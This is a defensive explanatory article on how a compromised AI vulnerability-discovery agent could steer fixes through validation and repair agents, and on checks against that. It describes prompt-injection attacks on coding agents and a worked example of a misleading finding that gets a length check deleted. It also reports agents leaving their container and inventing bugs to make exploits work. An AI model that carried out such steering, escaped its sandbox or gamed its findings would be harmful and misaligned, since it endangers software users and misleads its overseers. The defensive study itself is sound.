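# How a compromised discovery agent can steer security fixes, and how to prevent it

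## The pipeline, the compromised agent and what steering means

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never permitted, such as reveal another customer's data or run an intruder's commands. Security teams try to find these flaws before attackers do, and many now give much of the search to AI agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system, built around a language model, that plans, calls tools, acts in an outside environment and adjusts to what it observes.

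Teams often run several agents in a chain, in which one looks for vulnerabilities, another checks whether they are real, and a third writes the fix. One reason to automate is volume. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures that The Indian Express reported. But each agent in a chain depends on what the previous one hands over. If the first agent serves an attacker, the later agents can do harm even when they work as designed.

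### From source code to released fix

Published pipelines differ in names and number of steps, but most fit the outline below. OpenAI's Linux kernel pipeline, for example, starts with discovery, followed by reproduction, exploit testing, patch writing and human review.

| Stage | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Source code, an inventory of systems, earlier reports | Findings |
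| Validation | Findings, the code, often a runnable copy of the program | Confirmed, rejected and unsettled findings |
| Repair | A confirmed finding with its evidence, and the repository | A proposed change with tests |
| Review | The change, the finding and the test results | Approval, rejection or a request for more work |
| Release | An approved change | A deployed fix, sometimes with a retest |

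The *discovery agent* searches code or systems for vulnerabilities. It reports each result as a *finding*, which records the location, the claimed flaw, its severity, the evidence and often a suggested fix. The evidence may include a *proof of concept* (PoC), a program or input that triggers the claimed vulnerability. Findings vary widely in how much they include. *EviRepair* (2026), a research system for repairing vulnerabilities, starts from a sparse report and has its own agents gather the evidence, whereas a confirmed finding in Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) comes with a test and a proposed patch for the repair stage to adapt.

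A *validator*, which can be an agent, an ordinary program or a person, then decides whether the finding is real. MDASH, the system in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), has agents that argue for and against each finding, followed by agents that build and run triggering inputs. When an input runs, an *oracle*, a test outside the agents' judgement, determines whether a behaviour occurred. A crash detector is a common oracle. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the company's internal "Defense Factory", where reading the code is not enough and a finding becomes a validated vulnerability only with evidence of reproduction.

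*Blind validation* means checking a claim without seeing the reasoning of the agent that made it, and it takes deliberate design. In *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, Guillardoy and Nickels (2026) explain that Okta, an identity-management company, controlled which files each step passed to the next. Its aim was to keep the agents' working context small, though, and an agent could still open earlier findings if it decided it needed them.

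Some pipelines also sort findings before anyone acts on them. In *SHIELDS* (2026), a research system that hardens operating systems, a triage agent decides whether to fix each finding, discard it or flag it for a person. A fixed filter runs before that agent and keeps all partition and file-system changes out of automation, because a mistake there could leave the machine unable to start. The filter is a *gate*, a point that a finding or change may pass only if stated conditions hold.

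The *repair agent* writes the change meant to remove the vulnerability. In OpenAI's own security sprint, agents generated all the patches and tested them against running services, while people reviewed consequential changes. People can also review work earlier in the process. In one pipeline in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, judging agents filter the candidates and security engineers confirm the strongest by hand. To question a decision afterwards, reviewers need *provenance*, the record of which agent, tool and source each claim came from. Okta captured the session of every pipeline step, which preserved much of the information needed for provenance and let its experts go back and see what an agent had done.

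### How a discovery agent becomes compromised

A *compromised* agent produces output that serves an attacker or a wrong goal, whatever the cause. Researchers have most directly demonstrated compromise through hostile text. A discovery agent has to read code, documentation and bug reports that strangers wrote, and a language model cannot reliably separate material it should analyse from instructions it should follow. Security researchers call planting instructions in such material *prompt injection*.

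In July 2026 Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, published findings on agents that work inside code repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes his tests on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with configurations that the vendors ship or recommend. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. At execution, Google's did not enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. In workflows whose stages share a workspace, OpenAI's Codex treated state from one stage as trusted context in the next. A single untrusted GitHub issue could be enough for an attacker to get in, according to *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill's (2026) report on Novee's conference presentation that August.

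Meged treated the injected text as a delivery mechanism and placed the fault in the handoffs between components. One component approves a command because it looks safe, a later component publishes the output by default, and neither decision is wrong by itself. A vulnerability pipeline has a very similar structure. However, he tested general repository agents, and the attacks leaked secrets and bypassed restrictions. None of them filed a false vulnerability or steered a fix. The findings establish two conditions that steering needs, which are that an outsider's text can reach an agent with real authority and that later stages accept earlier decisions without checking them.

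The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* comes closer, because its researchers attacked agents during a security review. They planted misleading text and a disguised harmful program in a copy of an open-source library, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security. Both agents judged the program safe and ran it, which let the attacker run code on the reviewer's machine. From there, an attacker could presumably write the findings directly, without having to persuade the model. The brief also mentions a cruder attack, a blunt destructive instruction in another project's code, which Claude Code detected and halted but some other agents did not.

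An attacker can also tamper with the agent's components. Shahriar and colleagues list writing to an agent's memory and controlling a tool it invokes among an adversary's possible capabilities. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) points to the supply chain, because agents that analyse vulnerabilities often rely on third-party servers, skills and plugins, and users frequently do not know which libraries an agent installs. An agent with a tampered code-search tool might reason correctly from false information about the code. Someone who altered the underlying model could get the same result without any hostile text in the repository.

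An agent may also have a wrong goal of its own, though there is less evidence for this. SecurityWeek reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted outside the container they had been given. This shows that agents can exceed their assignment, but not whether one would falsify a finding. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edit the source code to make their own exploit work, then report the bug they have just created. That behavior could be described as either a wrong goal or a mistake.

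### What an adversary adds to honest error

The downstream stages work from the finding, which has the same effect whether malice or a mistake produced it. Guillardoy and Nickels observed that models regularly overrated the importance of their findings, for example by assuming that code was directly exposed to the internet when it was not. Okta's staff downgraded those findings. If they had accepted the ratings, engineers would have worked on the wrong problems first, and an attacker could have delayed more important fixes just by inflating a rating in the same way.

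An adversary can choose which *false alarms* (claims that safe code is vulnerable) to send to a validator. Suppose the validator wrongly accepts one in every hundred. An honest agent that makes a hundred such mistakes will get about one through, in a part of the code that nobody chose. An attacker who can predict which kind of false alarm the validator accepts will send that kind every time and choose the code it targets. OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after it tried to reproduce findings at runtime. That rate is good for its agents' ordinary output, but a deliberate attacker could get false alarms past the same check more often.

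Attackers can learn what a model will let through. The AI Now Institute notes that an attacker can watch which elements a model flags as unsafe and then alter or remove them one at a time. Meged described something similar: each vendor patch changed what counted as safe, and from that change he could tell where to look next. This is easier when two agents have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, because an attacker can test attacks on one and expect the other to fail in the same way.

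### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a description of the adversary, their goals, what they can reach and which parts of the system are assumed to be trustworthy. In the threat model here, the attacker controls everything the discovery agent says or omits, including the location, the claimed flaw, the severity, the evidence, any PoC or test, the suggested fix, and the number and order of findings. The attacker does not control the validator, the repair agent or the release rules, but may know how they work.

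*Steering* means changing what gets fixed, or how, through the discovery agent's output rather than the facts about the code. Taking over the repair agent directly is a serious breach but a different problem.

Real systems can break these assumptions in two ways. First, the hostile text that compromised the discovery agent may still be in the repository when the validator reads it, so the attacker may control both agents. Second, in a shared workspace, the discovery agent may be able to write files that the repair agent loads, which gives it more power than its findings alone would. Anyone applying the model to a real pipeline should check both points first. The evidence is also uneven. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that benchmarks heavily cover attacks through user queries and tool responses but largely neglect communication between agents, which is the channel that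 carries findings.

### Four outcomes

An image-reading library, for example, might have one real flaw. It uses the width in a file's header without checking it, so it can write past the end of a buffer. A compromised discovery agent could aim for four results.

**A harmful change.** The agent falsely reports a flaw in sound code, such as the function that checks digital signatures, and suggests a "fix" that weakens it. Pipelines without a compromised agent also sometimes ship bad changes. OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of its fixes, a rate that includes only problems somebody noticed.

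**A real flaw left unfixed.** The agent can deliberately omit the buffer flaw from its findings, which is *suppression*. It can also offer *false assurance*, a claim that vulnerable code is safe or already guarded, such as a statement that every caller checks the width first. Or it can report the flaw in a way that invites a shallow repair. *PatchBench* (2026) documents an unintentionally shallow repair in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. The fault was in the compiler, but the crash came later, in the virtual machine that runs the compiled code. A repair agent added a check at the crash point, but this guarded only one of several routines that read the malformed data, and the compiler kept producing that data. *PatchBench* uses the case to show why a patch that passes the supplied PoC may still leave the vulnerability in place.

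**The agent can divert effort to the wrong place.** It rates a trivial fault in another module as critical, and the engineers spend their week there. A vague finding can also misdirect them. When Microsoft examined MDASH's failures on CyberGym, a benchmark that supplies a description of each vulnerability, 82% of the findings that targeted the wrong area of code came from tasks whose descriptions were vague and named no function or file.

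A compromised agent can **flood reviewers** with hundreds of plausible findings, so that the real one waits in the queue or gets only a quick look from a tired reviewer. Unlike diversion, which can work with a single convincing claim, flooding depends on volume. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem without any attacker. In its sprint, 37% of the findings were duplicates, and the company paused routing findings until it could remove duplicates more effectively.

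### A working measure

Since honest agents produce all four outcomes too, a count of bad results cannot show how much an attacker achieved. The following measure is this reference's own:

*Steering = P(outcome, with the compromised agent) − P(outcome, with an honest agent)*

Both probabilities refer to the same code, the same later stages and one outcome defined in advance. For flooding, that outcome needs a definition someone can check, such as "a real critical finding waits more than thirty days for a reviewer". A value of 0 means the compromise does not change how often the outcome occurs, and a value of 1 means the outcome always occurs with the compromised agent and never with the honest one. Studies of attacks on agents usually report an attack success rate, which corresponds to the first term alone. That rate overstates the attacker's contribution when honest agents often fail in the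 same way.

Microsoft reports that MDASH rediscovered 96% of 28 known vulnerabilities in one Windows component, so an honest run missed about 4%. If a compromised version suppressed one of these flaws and nothing else ever looked for it, the flaw would certainly stay unfixed. Subtracting the 4% chance that an honest run would also miss it, steering could reach about 0.96, assuming that the later stages repair everything they receive. If the honest agent found only half the flaws, the same suppression would score 0.5, so a team can lose more when a better discovery agent is compromised.

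The measure covers probability but doesn't account for damage, so a steering value of 0.01 for a change to signature checking may matter more than 0.5 for an outcome that only wastes an afternoon. The value depends on how much the later stages find out for themselves. The discovery agent decides less when a validator reproduces the flaw in untouched code or a repair agent works out the cause from the source. The agent also makes a claim about code it doesn't report if the team treats that code as sound. Steering is possible wherever later stages accept the agent's claims, suggested fix or tests without checking them independently.

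## How a false claim passes from one agent to the next

A discovery agent can steer a fix only if later agents accept its claim. Several studies from 2026 planted false or slanted material in a chain of agents and followed it to the end. The agents wrote financial reports, judged political questions or answered quiz questions, and none handled vulnerabilities. The results are therefore more useful for understanding how false claims spread than for predicting how often they would spread in security work.

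### What a handoff removes

Suppose an honest discovery agent examines the buffer flaw in the image-reading library. It writes that the flaw looks harmless because the three callers it opened all check the width first, and adds that it did not open the other eight. A summarising step shortens this to "callers validate the width". The repair agent receives "input validated upstream" and leaves the flaw unfixed. Anyone could have checked the original claim against the three named callers, but the final version has no source or stated confidence.

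*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies how unsupported claims change as they pass through five agents in sequence. Each agent may rephrase, expand or alter a claim, which makes it hard to tell whether an earlier or later agent introduced it. A team that learns its discovery agent was compromised has to withdraw that agent's claims, and it can't do so if later records no longer show which claims those were. One remedy is to keep structured records that link each claim to its source.

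An agent's uncertainty is lost in a similar way. In an example from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), an agent searches the web to compare dates connected with company founders. It may be unsure which founder the question refers to, but its answer reads as a confident comparison. A verifier that receives only the answer has no indication that it should check more carefully.

Memory tools can make this worse, because they extract "facts" from a conversation and store them for later steps. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) shows such a tool turning a casual, hedged remark into a dated assertion with no hedge, which an agent then relied on to grant unauthorised access. On all five models in the study, one wrong memory carried through the whole downstream chain. The main case involves no attacker. The remark was once true, but the correction never reached the memory store. A compromised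 discovery agent can leave out the hedges from the start, but it still benefits from the handoff because a later agent treats its claim as already established.

### Early and late checks

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measures how quickly a false claim becomes harder to catch in a chain of four agents that turns company filings into a short report. A Researcher extracts figures, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a Writer produces the prose and a Reviewer checks it for internal consistency. Only the Researcher sees the filings, and each later agent sees only the text from the one before.

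A program altered 346 figures across 140 questions immediately after the Researcher's step. It changed dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In the paper's illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chains, and the Reviewer approves the passage as sound reasoning.

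The study treats these as four states of the same error and tests two detectors on each. The model GPT-4o judges plausibility without seeing the correct figures, and a simple program compares numbers with reference values.

| Output of | Form of the false figure | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the number matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raw fact | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | Derived calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% |
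| Writer | Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | Approved conclusion ("invisible") | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Both detectors' performance drops most at the first handoff, where a number that anyone could look up is used to calculate another number. Part of the drop may be harmless, though, because later agents sometimes leave a figure out, and the detectors then have nothing to catch.

Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline again on a different model, with a number-matching gate after each of the first three agents. They calculated "escape" probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, where escape is 1 minus the share of planted errors that the gate flagged. They take the last figure as proof that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the time they reach the Reviewer. However, the shares appear to be fractions of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. The last column below is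 this reference's own calculation and counts only the errors still present at each gate.

| Gate after | Flagged, of all errors | "Escape" | Errors still in the text | Flagged, of those still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% | 44% |

Detection still gets worse, but far less steeply than the escape figures suggest. The paper's formula for survival has the same problem. It multiplies the three probabilities to get 10.6%, which is valid only if each rate describes the errors that reach that gate. In the experiment, 23.1% of the errors passed all three gates without a flag, and 16.2% were still in the final report.

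Without any check, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report. With a single check at the end, 58.4% survived, compared with 16.2% with the three gates. But no agent came after the end check to make corrections, so it could hardly have lowered survival however many errors it found. The difference between the end check and the gates therefore reflects whether an agent could act on a warning as much as it reflects timing.

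The figures supporting early checks are firmer. The three gates together flagged 266 errors, and the first gate flagged 261 of them. An early warning also reaches agents before they have built calculations and explanations on the false number. But after the first gate, 70.2% of the planted figures still appeared in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked run. The steepest fall came after the second gate had repeated the warning. Singh and Pawar did not test the first gate alone, so its share of the final result is uncertain.

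The equivalent in a vulnerability pipeline is to check a finding at the first handoff, while it still names a file, a line and a missing condition. The check should compare the claim with the code, because an attacker can craft a false claim to pass a check that only judges plausibility. When models judged the Researcher's raw figures by plausibility, even the best caught only 87.0% of the altered ones. The models caught 71–98% of the altered percentages, which often looked absurd, but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts, which usually stayed within a believable range.

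### Later agents with their own evidence

Singh and Pawar's later agents had nothing to compare the claim with. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, gave every agent the evidence. Chains of three agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in the 2025 recall votes. All the agents read the same background pages and official posts. Only the first also read the intended influence, ten genuine social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. Each agent then passed on its stance, confidence and reasons.

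On a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for), the comments shifted the first agent's stance by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, a fall of 54% over two handoffs. Hiding the comments from the later two agents explains only part of this fall. In another set of runs, where all three agents could read the comments, the average shift in the later two was just 0.032 larger, at roughly 0.12 instead of 0.09. Much of the correction came from each agent rereading the evidence. When an agent received a stance that differed from the one it would have reached alone, it moved away from the received stance 42% of the time and on average recovered about a quarter of the distance between the two.

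The content of the first agent's message mattered more. When the later agents received the full message, they ended 0.097 away from the judgments they made from the evidence alone. The distance was 0.067 when they received the reasons without a numerical stance, and only 0.021 when they received the stance and confidence without the reasons. So most of the influence came from the free text. In a security finding, that is the paragraph explaining why the code is dangerous or safe. A severity rating alone would probably have less influence on a reader who also has the code.

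An auditor reading the transcripts would have missed the manipulation. Only 4.9% of the agents' reasons restated a claim from the comments, but the rest still moved by 0.147. The comments mainly made the tone of the reasoning more negative. Making the comments more extreme roughly doubled the effect, but increasing their number from ten to fifty weakened it.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also found that errors can shrink along a chain. Their agents wrote about general-knowledge topics, and each one saw the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written. Over three agents, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents lost some true content while removing unsupported claims. The models made these errors themselves, and Hsu and colleagues used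 a fixed set of comments, so neither result covers an attacker who words a claim to survive rereading.

### Feedback, retries and shared memory

Many pipelines also send work backwards, for instance when a validator returns a finding and asks for more evidence. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how such links affect a false claim. They represent the agents as a directed graph, with a link from agent *j* to agent *i* if *j*'s output enters *i*'s context. The matrix *A* has a 1 for each link and a 0 everywhere else. No agent has a link to itself.

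Two rates describe the agents. The transmission rate β is the chance that a claim in one agent's output leads the next agent to adopt it in a given round. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in that round. If *s*(*t*) lists each agent's probability of holding the claim in round *t*, and few agents hold it so far, then

*s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *s* unchanged. The long-run growth factor per round is 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), and it exceeds 1 when

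*βρ(A) > δ.*

The term ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. Informally, it measures how fast the number of routes through the graph multiplies as the routes get longer. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so the radius is 0. Adding one feedback link creates a single loop that a claim can follow forever, so the radius is 1 wherever in the chain the link returns. If all four agents read each other, every route has three ways to continue, so the radius is 3.

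| Arrangement of four agents | Spectral radius | A falsehood grows if |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | Never |
| The same chain with one feedback link | 1 | β > δ |
| Every agent reads every other | 3 | 3β > δ |

With illustrative values of β = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 for the one-way chain, so the claim eventually fades. Adding one feedback link raises the factor to 1.8, and the claim spreads until most agents hold it.

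But a false claim can still travel down a chain with a radius of 0. A claim with a 90% chance of passing each handoff reaches the fourth agent 73% of the time, and reaching the repair agent once may be enough to steer a fix. Xie and colleagues planted a harmless codeword in a one-way chain of five agents, and it reached 92% coverage. Their condition describes sustained growth, and they call it a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

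Retries add a second problem because each one gives the sender another chance to get a false claim accepted. If a validator has a 30% chance of accepting a false claim and judges every resubmission afresh, three attempts raise the chance to 66%. A compromised discovery agent will not correct itself, and it can use each rejection to make the next version more convincing. It therefore makes sense to limit resubmissions and to require that each one include new evidence, not just new wording.

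Shared memory is close to the case in the last row of the table, since each agent reads what all the others have written. A claim also stays in memory after the agents that used it have finished, so the correction rate for a stored claim is close to zero until someone deletes the claim. Singh and Pawar recommend verifying a claim before any agent writes it to memory. Shared workspaces, like the ones in which Codex trusted an earlier stage's state, can also link agents in ways that don't appear in a diagram of the pipeline.

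How far a false claim spreads also depends on which agent it starts from. In two frameworks where a coordinating agent relays all messages, a claim planted in the coordinator spread to every agent. The same claim planted in an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A compromised discovery agent is therefore more dangerous if it also assigns work or summarises for the rest of the team.

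### Detection without rollback

Xie and colleagues also attacked six agent frameworks with messages containing a false claim, such as a changed data source. The claim rarely reached the final product when they inserted it plainly. They then framed it as a security matter, such as an emergency patch for a vulnerability that did not exist. This version corrupted 77–100% of the final products in five of the frameworks and 33–47% in the sixth. Of the study's tests, this one most resembles a vulnerability pipeline, where almost every message from the discovery agent is a security warning and an urgent tone would not stand out.

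Their defence sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims and compares each one with claims it has already confirmed. Depending on the setting, it verifies all, some or none of the uncertain claims against outside evidence. It forwards those it has not verified, tagged as uncertain. If it finds a contradiction, it blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the false claim and lets the rest through. Averaged over the tests, 89–94% of runs ended without the false claim in the final product, depending on how strict the setting was.

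The researchers then switched off the blocking and rollback but left the screening and verification running. Only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence, although this version processed almost five times as much text as the undefended system. The false claim remained in the agents' context, and they kept using it.

Singh and Pawar saw a milder version of this. Their gates flagged 76.9% of the planted errors, but the pipeline corrected only 54.0%. In about a third of the flagged cases, the next agent dropped the false figure without supplying the correct one. To roll back a finding, a security team has to mark it as rejected and withdraw whatever later agents derived from it, including summaries, tests, memory entries and draft patches.

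### Differences between agents

The growth condition uses one transmission rate for the whole system, but some agents adopt errors more readily than others. When Hsu and colleagues changed which model read the comments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved by 0.28, GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.07.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built these differences into a model called REPA. For each agent, they compare a normal run with one that contains a planted error. They separately estimate how the error changes the agent's input and how the agent turns that changed input into output. REPA then combines the estimates along the actual workflow to predict the error's effect on the final answer.

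REPA's predictions ranked the test conditions from weak to strong spread with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A single formula relating the planted error to the final answer reached 0.47. This supports treating agents separately, but only indirectly, because REPA also uses information about where the error enters and which agents it passes through. REPA predicted the amount of spread less well than the ranking, with an average error of 0.22–0.24, compared with 0.25–0.26 for the single formula. The model that scored the changes could also see which error the researchers had planted, though it was told to ignore it.

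The same experiments are relevant to hostile text in a repository, which several agents may read. A planted factual error lowered accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average when every agent that read the shared input saw it, and by about 2–4 points when only one agent did. A validator that reads the same poisoned comment as the discovery agent may therefore be a much bigger problem than one that reads only the discovery agent's report.

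Feedback did not always do harm. With one of the three models, when the error was in the shared input, accuracy fell from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a limited number of feedback rounds, compared with a fall from 38% to 8% in one with densely connected agents. A feedback link can carry a correction as well as an error, and which one spreads depends on the agents it connects.

REPA can also help a team choose which agents to check when it can't check them all. Yu and colleagues used it to choose one agent per workflow and gave that agent retrieved evidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over no retrieval, with 16% more text processing. A security team could make similar measurements by planting known false findings in a test copy of its pipeline and recording which agents repeat them.

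### From these tests to code

One of Xie and colleagues' three task sets, in which agents load a data file and analyse it in Python, is the closest of these experiments to software work. Even this set doesn't include finding or repairing vulnerabilities.

Code has one clear advantage over the financial reports in that the source stays available. If an agent reports that a function never checks the width, any later agent can open the file and look. A repair pipeline with access to the repository therefore resembles Hsu and colleagues' chain more than Singh and Pawar's, and false claims should lose influence along the way if later agents reopen the code. Access doesn't guarantee that they will. In the codeword-free version of Xie and colleagues' spread test, which used an outdated notice about a data source, every agent ended up relying on the notice in five of six frameworks, including some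 with a reviewer.

Some claims in a finding are also about things outside the code, such as whether a service faces the internet or whether another team's gateway filters the input, and the repository may not show whether they are true. Other claims are much easier to make than to check. To confirm that every caller checks the width, an agent has to find and read all of them, because a single caller that skips the check makes the claim false.

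The small shifts in Hsu and colleagues' study may also understate the risk. A stance can move slightly without changing the verdict, but a pipeline usually must either act on a finding or close it. If the validator accepts "already guarded" once, the investigation may end, and no later agent will have a reason to open the file.

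## How the contents of a finding shape the repair

Once a validator confirms a finding, the repair agent must decide where to edit, what to change and when to stop. The finding suggests an answer to each of these, but validation often establishes only that the reported bug exists, so a finding about a real bug can still lead to a harmful fix.

### What each field can decide

The location given in a finding influences which files the repair agent opens first and often where it makes the change. Even an accurate location can lead to a shallow repair, like the one in mruby, if it includes the crash point but not the code that caused the crash.

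The cause given in a finding determines what the repair agent changes. If the finding attributes a crash to a missing check, the agent adds one. If it attributes the crash to an existing check, the agent may loosen or delete that check, so the same crash can lead to a safer or a more dangerous program. The cause usually appears in free text, which carried most of the influence in Hsu and colleagues' chains of agents.

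A finding's severity rating affects how soon the team acts and how drastic a change it will accept. The team can justify switching off a feature or shortening a review if a flaw is rated critical, but can leave a low-rated flaw in the queue for months. Urgent wording can add to the pressure, as it did in Xie and colleagues' tests.

A suggested fix can replace the agent's own design, but it can also help the agent repair the bug. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, rewrote bug reports to lead agents to add vulnerabilities. One model, GPT-5-Mini, repaired 55.3% of the original bugs from ordinary reports and 63.5% from the rewritten ones. The researchers think the extra implementation guidance in the rewritten reports may explain the gain. Removing every suggested fix could therefore prevent some good repairs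 as well as bad ones.

The regression test should fail before the fix and pass after it, and the repair agent uses it to decide when to stop. A shallow patch can pass a weak test. A test that requires the wrong behaviour is worse, because a correct patch will fail it. When a finding includes both a test and a patch, as Cloudflare's do, a compromised discovery agent could supply a bad patch and a test that the patch will pass.

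There is little evidence on how much each field contributes by itself. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, treat the error trace, the stated requirement and the code that reproduces the bug as the main signals that guide a repair agent. Their attack relies on this assumption, but they did not measure each field's effect separately.

### The Debian OpenSSL error

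In 2006 an accurate warning led Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, to accidentally break the random number generator in its copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library. No attacker was involved.

Encryption keys are secure only if nobody can guess the random numbers used to make them. OpenSSL keeps a pool of unpredictable data and mixes new data into it with `MD_Update`. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, explains that two calls to `MD_Update` looked almost the same. The random number generator depended on the call in the function that adds new data to the pool, but developers could safely disable the one in the function that returns random bytes.

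Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, correctly warned that these calls used memory the program had never filled. OpenSSL's developers had chosen to mix in whatever was in that memory because they thought it might help and could do no harm. In April 2006 a user asked Debian, in *Bug#363516* (2006), to make the generator run without the warnings.

The maintainer then misjudged the cause. According to Cox, one early reporter had a correct fix, but the maintainer argued that the fault must be in the shared function because several callers triggered the warning. He asked OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both calls and admitted, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (random number generator). His message quoted the two lines without naming the functions they belonged to. Someone with an OpenSSL address favoured removing them if that helped with debugging, and a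 second reply supported the change.

Debian marked the bug as fixed on 14 May, but the change had no effect at first because the modified file was in the wrong place and the build did not use it (Kinkhorst, 2008, *Bug#363516*). The maintainer moved the file in version 0.9.8c-1, which Debian uploaded on 17 September 2006, according to advisory DSA-1571 (Weimer, 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*).

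From then on, the function meant to add new data to the pool no longer did so. The only input that still varied unpredictably was the process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program. An affected system could therefore generate only 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size. SSH keys control logins to remote machines, and an attacker could try all 32,767. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives a total of 294,912 keys per key size because it also counts differences between machine architectures. The flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, Debian's *CVE-2008-0166*, lists brute-force guessing of keys as the danger.

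OpenSSL also kept a running estimate of how much unpredictable data it had received and returned an error if the estimate was too low. After the call was deleted, nothing entered the pool, but other code still raised the estimate, so this check did not catch the problem. Testing the output would not have helped much either, because each run produced numbers that looked random and the problem appeared only when someone compared separate runs. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught it.

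Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Debian published its advisory on 13 May 2008, almost twenty months after the upload. Updating OpenSSL did not repair the keys it had already generated, so Weimer told users to replace them all. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) scanned more than 50,000 web servers, found vulnerable certificates on 751, and described the rate of fixing as extremely slow. According to Heninger, researchers still found the weak keys on 31,111 SSH hosts in 2013.

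Valgrind reported only a symptom and its location, and people inferred the wrong cause and chose the harmful remedy. A discovery agent usually puts the symptom, location, cause and remedy in one finding, so a compromised agent could attach "remove this call" to a warning that anyone can reproduce. A validator that ran Valgrind before and after the change would have reproduced the warning and then found it gone, which would have looked like proof of a successful fix.

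### A crash blamed on a length check

An invented example shows how an attacker could do this deliberately. Suppose a function in an image-reading library copies an image file's text comment into a 256-byte buffer. The function first checks the comment's length and, if it is too long, jumps to a cleanup routine. That routine tries to release memory through a pointer that the function has not set yet, and the program crashes.

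A compromised discovery agent reports the crash and attaches a file with a 260-byte comment that triggers it every time. The agent gives the length check as the location and claims that the check wrongly rejects valid comments and leaves the program in a broken state. It suggests removing the check and includes a regression test that requires the 260-byte file to load. A validator runs the file, sees the crash and confirms the finding.

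A repair agent that accepts the claimed cause deletes the check. The program then never reaches the faulty cleanup routine, so the crash disappears and the file loads. The last four bytes of the comment run past the end of the buffer but land in unused space, so the supplied test passes. The existing tests also pass because none of them tries a comment that is too long. The original bug could only crash the program, but now anyone can send a 5,000-byte comment that overwrites nearby memory, which might let them run their own code.

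A repair agent that establishes the cause itself starts with the same file but ignores the explanation. It runs the unmodified program, finds that the crash happens in the cleanup routine, and traces the bad pointer back through the function. At the start, it sets the pointer to an empty value that the cleanup routine safely ignores. This stops the crash and leaves the length check in place. The agent also looks at what the check protects and finds the copy into the 256-byte buffer.

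| Comment length | Original code | Check removed | Pointer set, check kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bytes | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| 260 bytes | Crashes | Loads, but writes 4 bytes past the buffer | Rejects the comment safely |
| 5,000 bytes | Crashes | Overwrites nearby memory | Rejects the comment safely |

The correct patch fails the supplied regression test because the library still refuses to load the 260-byte file. An agent that must pass this test may discard the correct patch and delete the check instead. It therefore has to question the test as well as the cause, for example by looking up the longest comment the library is meant to accept. Testing the finished patch with much longer comments would also expose the overflow.

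### Attacks on repair agents

Two studies measured how often a misleading report about a real bug leads an agent to write a vulnerable patch. Both manipulated bug reports like those users file on GitHub, which stand in here for a discovery agent's findings. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. Most of these bugs are not security vulnerabilities.

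Chen and colleagues published the first study in September 2025 and called their attack SWExploit. They tested three repair agents, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and ExpeRepair, with up to five Claude and Gemini models each, for twelve combinations in total. They counted a patch as vulnerable if other code called the function containing the planted flaw and a static checker, which examines code without running it, flagged that flaw. In the main experiment, the flaw let an attacker run commands on the machine.

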